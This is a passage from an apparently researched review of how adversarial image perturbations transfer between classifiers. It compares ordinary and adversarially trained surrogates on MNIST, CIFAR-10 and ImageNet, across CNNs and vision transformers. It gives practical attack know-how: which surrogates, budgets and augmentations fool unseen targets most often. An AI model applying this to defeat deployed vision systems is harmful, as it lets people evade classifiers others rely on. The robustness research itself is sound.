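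Finding the exact minimum number of images would require an impractical search, so they estimated it with repeated ensemble attacks. They attacked all the models at once by averaging their losses, set aside the models that the resulting image fooled, and repeated the attack on the rest. The resulting count is an upper bound, because a better attack might need fewer images.

They compared three groups of 20 MNIST classifiers:

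| Group | What differed between its models | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low variety | Random starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium variety | Also the training sample, image distortions and weight decay | 98.3% |
| High variety | Also the architecture (16 convolutional, 4 fully connected) | 99.2% |

With a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 out of 255, the high-variety group needed substantially more images than the other two. It also needed the most images at larger budgets.

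This matches the prediction, but the groups differ in more than variety. Only the high-variety group contains convolutional networks. If these are harder to fool on MNIST, that group would need more images even if its members shared their weaknesses. Testing a group of 20 convolutional networks with the same design would help separate the two explanations.

A second experiment avoids this problem by following the same models over time. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 as a teacher, used it to label 240,000 more images of digits, and continued training the high-variety group on them. Fooling 85% of the group then took substantially fewer images, but attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so the models had become more alike in their weaknesses.

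Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attributed this to the shared teacher, which agrees with the earlier finding that training a network on another's outputs makes their decision regions more similar. But the teacher was 99.5% accurate on MNIST, so most of its labels were probably correct. All 20 models were also trained on the same new images. Training them on those images with the true labels would show whether the teacher or the shared data mattered more.

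This measure records whether the models' regions of error overlap within the budget. Of the three kinds of similarity, it is closest to nearby boundaries, but two boundaries can be far apart and still leave such an overlap if the attacker can go past both.

### Boundary geometry depends on training more than design

Paiton and colleagues measured how far boundaries lie from an image and how sharply they curve. They compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

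The two ordinarily trained networks had boundaries at nearly the same distances from the images. Adversarial training put the boundaries much farther away. Perturbations of length 0.25 toward each image's nearest boundary (an RMSD of about 1.2) left an ordinary network with 2% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 80%. At length 1, their accuracies were 0% and 36%. Adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter, especially in the directions where they came closest to the image. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet's boundaries were farther away than the ResNet's, but this gap was much smaller than the one between training methods.

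The random starting weights mattered less. In a check on MNIST with five training runs, the distance to the boundary varied less across runs for a single image than across images for a single network. Some images lie closer to the boundary regardless of which run produced the network, which may be why some are easier to attack across a set of models.

Aligned boundaries must lie at similar distances, but similar distances do not prove that boundaries align. One network's boundary could be 0.2 away in one direction and another's 0.2 away in a perpendicular direction. The results still suggest that training methods should affect transfer more than architectures do, and studies of adversarially trained surrogates can test this.

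### Who fools whom

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, collected ordinary versions of 36 ImageNet architectures and trained an adversarial version of each. For the transfer test, they used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over 20 darkened copies of the image, and the budget was 16 out of 255. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 images, where lower figures mean more transfer:

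| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, and the gap was larger when the target was also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues called this a paradox because defending one model produces a better tool for attacking others.

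The columns are not directly comparable because the adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, labelling only about 50% to 69% of images correctly without an attack. The 48.1% therefore includes many errors they would have made anyway, and it overstates the damage that ordinary surrogates did to them. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because the targets are the same.

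These networks were also only slightly robust. Awad and colleagues had trained them against changes of at most 2 but attacked them with changes of up to 16. A direct iterated attack with a budget of 5 reduced the accuracy of most of them to below 13%. Their boundaries were thus well within the transfer attack's budget, so its success depended on whether changes computed on a surrogate would move images towards those boundaries.

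Adversarially trained surrogates could fool other adversarially trained networks, but ordinary surrogates mostly could not. This suggests that adversarially trained networks have decision boundaries close to one another in directions that the gradients of ordinary networks seldom follow. Adversarially trained surrogates also fooled ordinary networks more often than other ordinary networks did, so the boundaries of ordinary networks appear to come close in those directions as well.

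Shared features could explain why this relationship is one-sided, since altering an animal's shape can fool both kinds of network but altering fine texture fools only those that rely on it. Awad and colleagues illustrated this with maps of the pixels that influenced each network's prediction for a photograph of an ostrich. The adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. The maps show the kind of difference that would make the relationship one-sided, but one photograph cannot establish that this is the cause.

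### From convolutional networks to transformers

Vision transformers are a difficult test of the claim that decision boundaries align, because they process images very differently from the convolutional networks of 2016. Mahmood and colleagues reported in 2021 that adversarial examples transferred poorly between the two. Taken alone, that result suggests that boundaries align only among models with the same broad type of architecture.

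Newer experiments show that much of the gap depends on the surrogate's training. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, built untargeted examples on an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using a ten-step momentum attack with a budget of 16. They tested 1,000 images on four ordinary networks with other designs. These are the error rates, which include mistakes that the targets would have made anyway:

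| Target | Type | Built on the ordinary ResNet-50 | Built on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 51.9% | 86.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional, with ideas from transformers | 48.3% | 66.9% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 40.9% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 34.9% | 82.3% |

With the ordinary surrogate, both transformers were harder to fool than both convolutional networks, as the 2021 finding would suggest. With the adversarially trained surrogate, ViT-B/16 went from the most resistant target to the second most vulnerable, and was much easier to fool than ConvNeXt. So for most images, ViT-B/16's decision boundary lay within the perturbation budget in a direction that an attacker could compute on a convolutional network, although the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient approximated that direction poorly.

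Architecture still affects how well attacks transfer. When both the surrogate and the target were adversarially trained, Awad and colleagues found that the target's accuracy averaged 9.0% under attacks between convolutional networks and 12.0% for the one pair of transformers. They plotted the results for attacks between the two types without giving figures, but the overall average of 13.2% implies about 22% for those ten pairs, if all the averages weight each pair equally. Attacks between types were therefore weaker, though the targets still misclassified most images.

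Both studies used untargeted attacks for these comparisons. The results show that perturbations in some of the same directions can cross the decision boundaries of both convolutional networks and transformers, but they don't show whether both then give the same wrong label. Checking for matching wrong labels would be a stricter test of alignment, as it was for the 2016 maps.

### When robustness makes a worse surrogate

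The advantage of adversarially trained surrogates reversed on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8, examples produced on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled an ordinary VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 83.9% of the time on average. Examples from two adversarially trained surrogates fooled them only 29.1% and 24.9% of the time.

One likely reason is that an attack with a budget of 8 may never cross the boundary of a surrogate that withstands most changes of that size, and so may find no good direction for crossing another network's boundary. On ImageNet, the budget was larger, and a surrogate trained against changes of only 2 produced an 82.1% success rate, better than the 76.0% average for the surrogate in the table. Jiang and Chen also reproduced an earlier finding that attacks transfer best from slightly robust surrogates. More robustness does not always help the attacker, so the training method alone does not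 determine which networks' weaknesses a surrogate shares.

Their main experiment may help explain why some robustness helps. Random resizing and padding, which many transfer attacks apply at each step, raised the ordinary ResNet-50's average attack success on ImageNet from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the adversarially trained network's from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen proposed that resizing shifts both networks' gradients by a similar amount but also averages away random fluctuations. The averaging helps an ordinary network more than the shift hurts it because its gradient has many fluctuations, whereas an adversarially trained network's gradient has few, so resizing mainly does harm.

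They described this as only a candidate mechanism because their simplified model did not describe the measured gradients well. It does fit two independent results. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, and Wu and colleagues had obtained gains in 2018 by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. If it is right, ordinary networks may share more of their boundaries' broad shape than their gradients show, and a slightly robust surrogate shows that shape with less noise. Even with the harmful resizing left on, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was still the better surrogate by seven percentage points.
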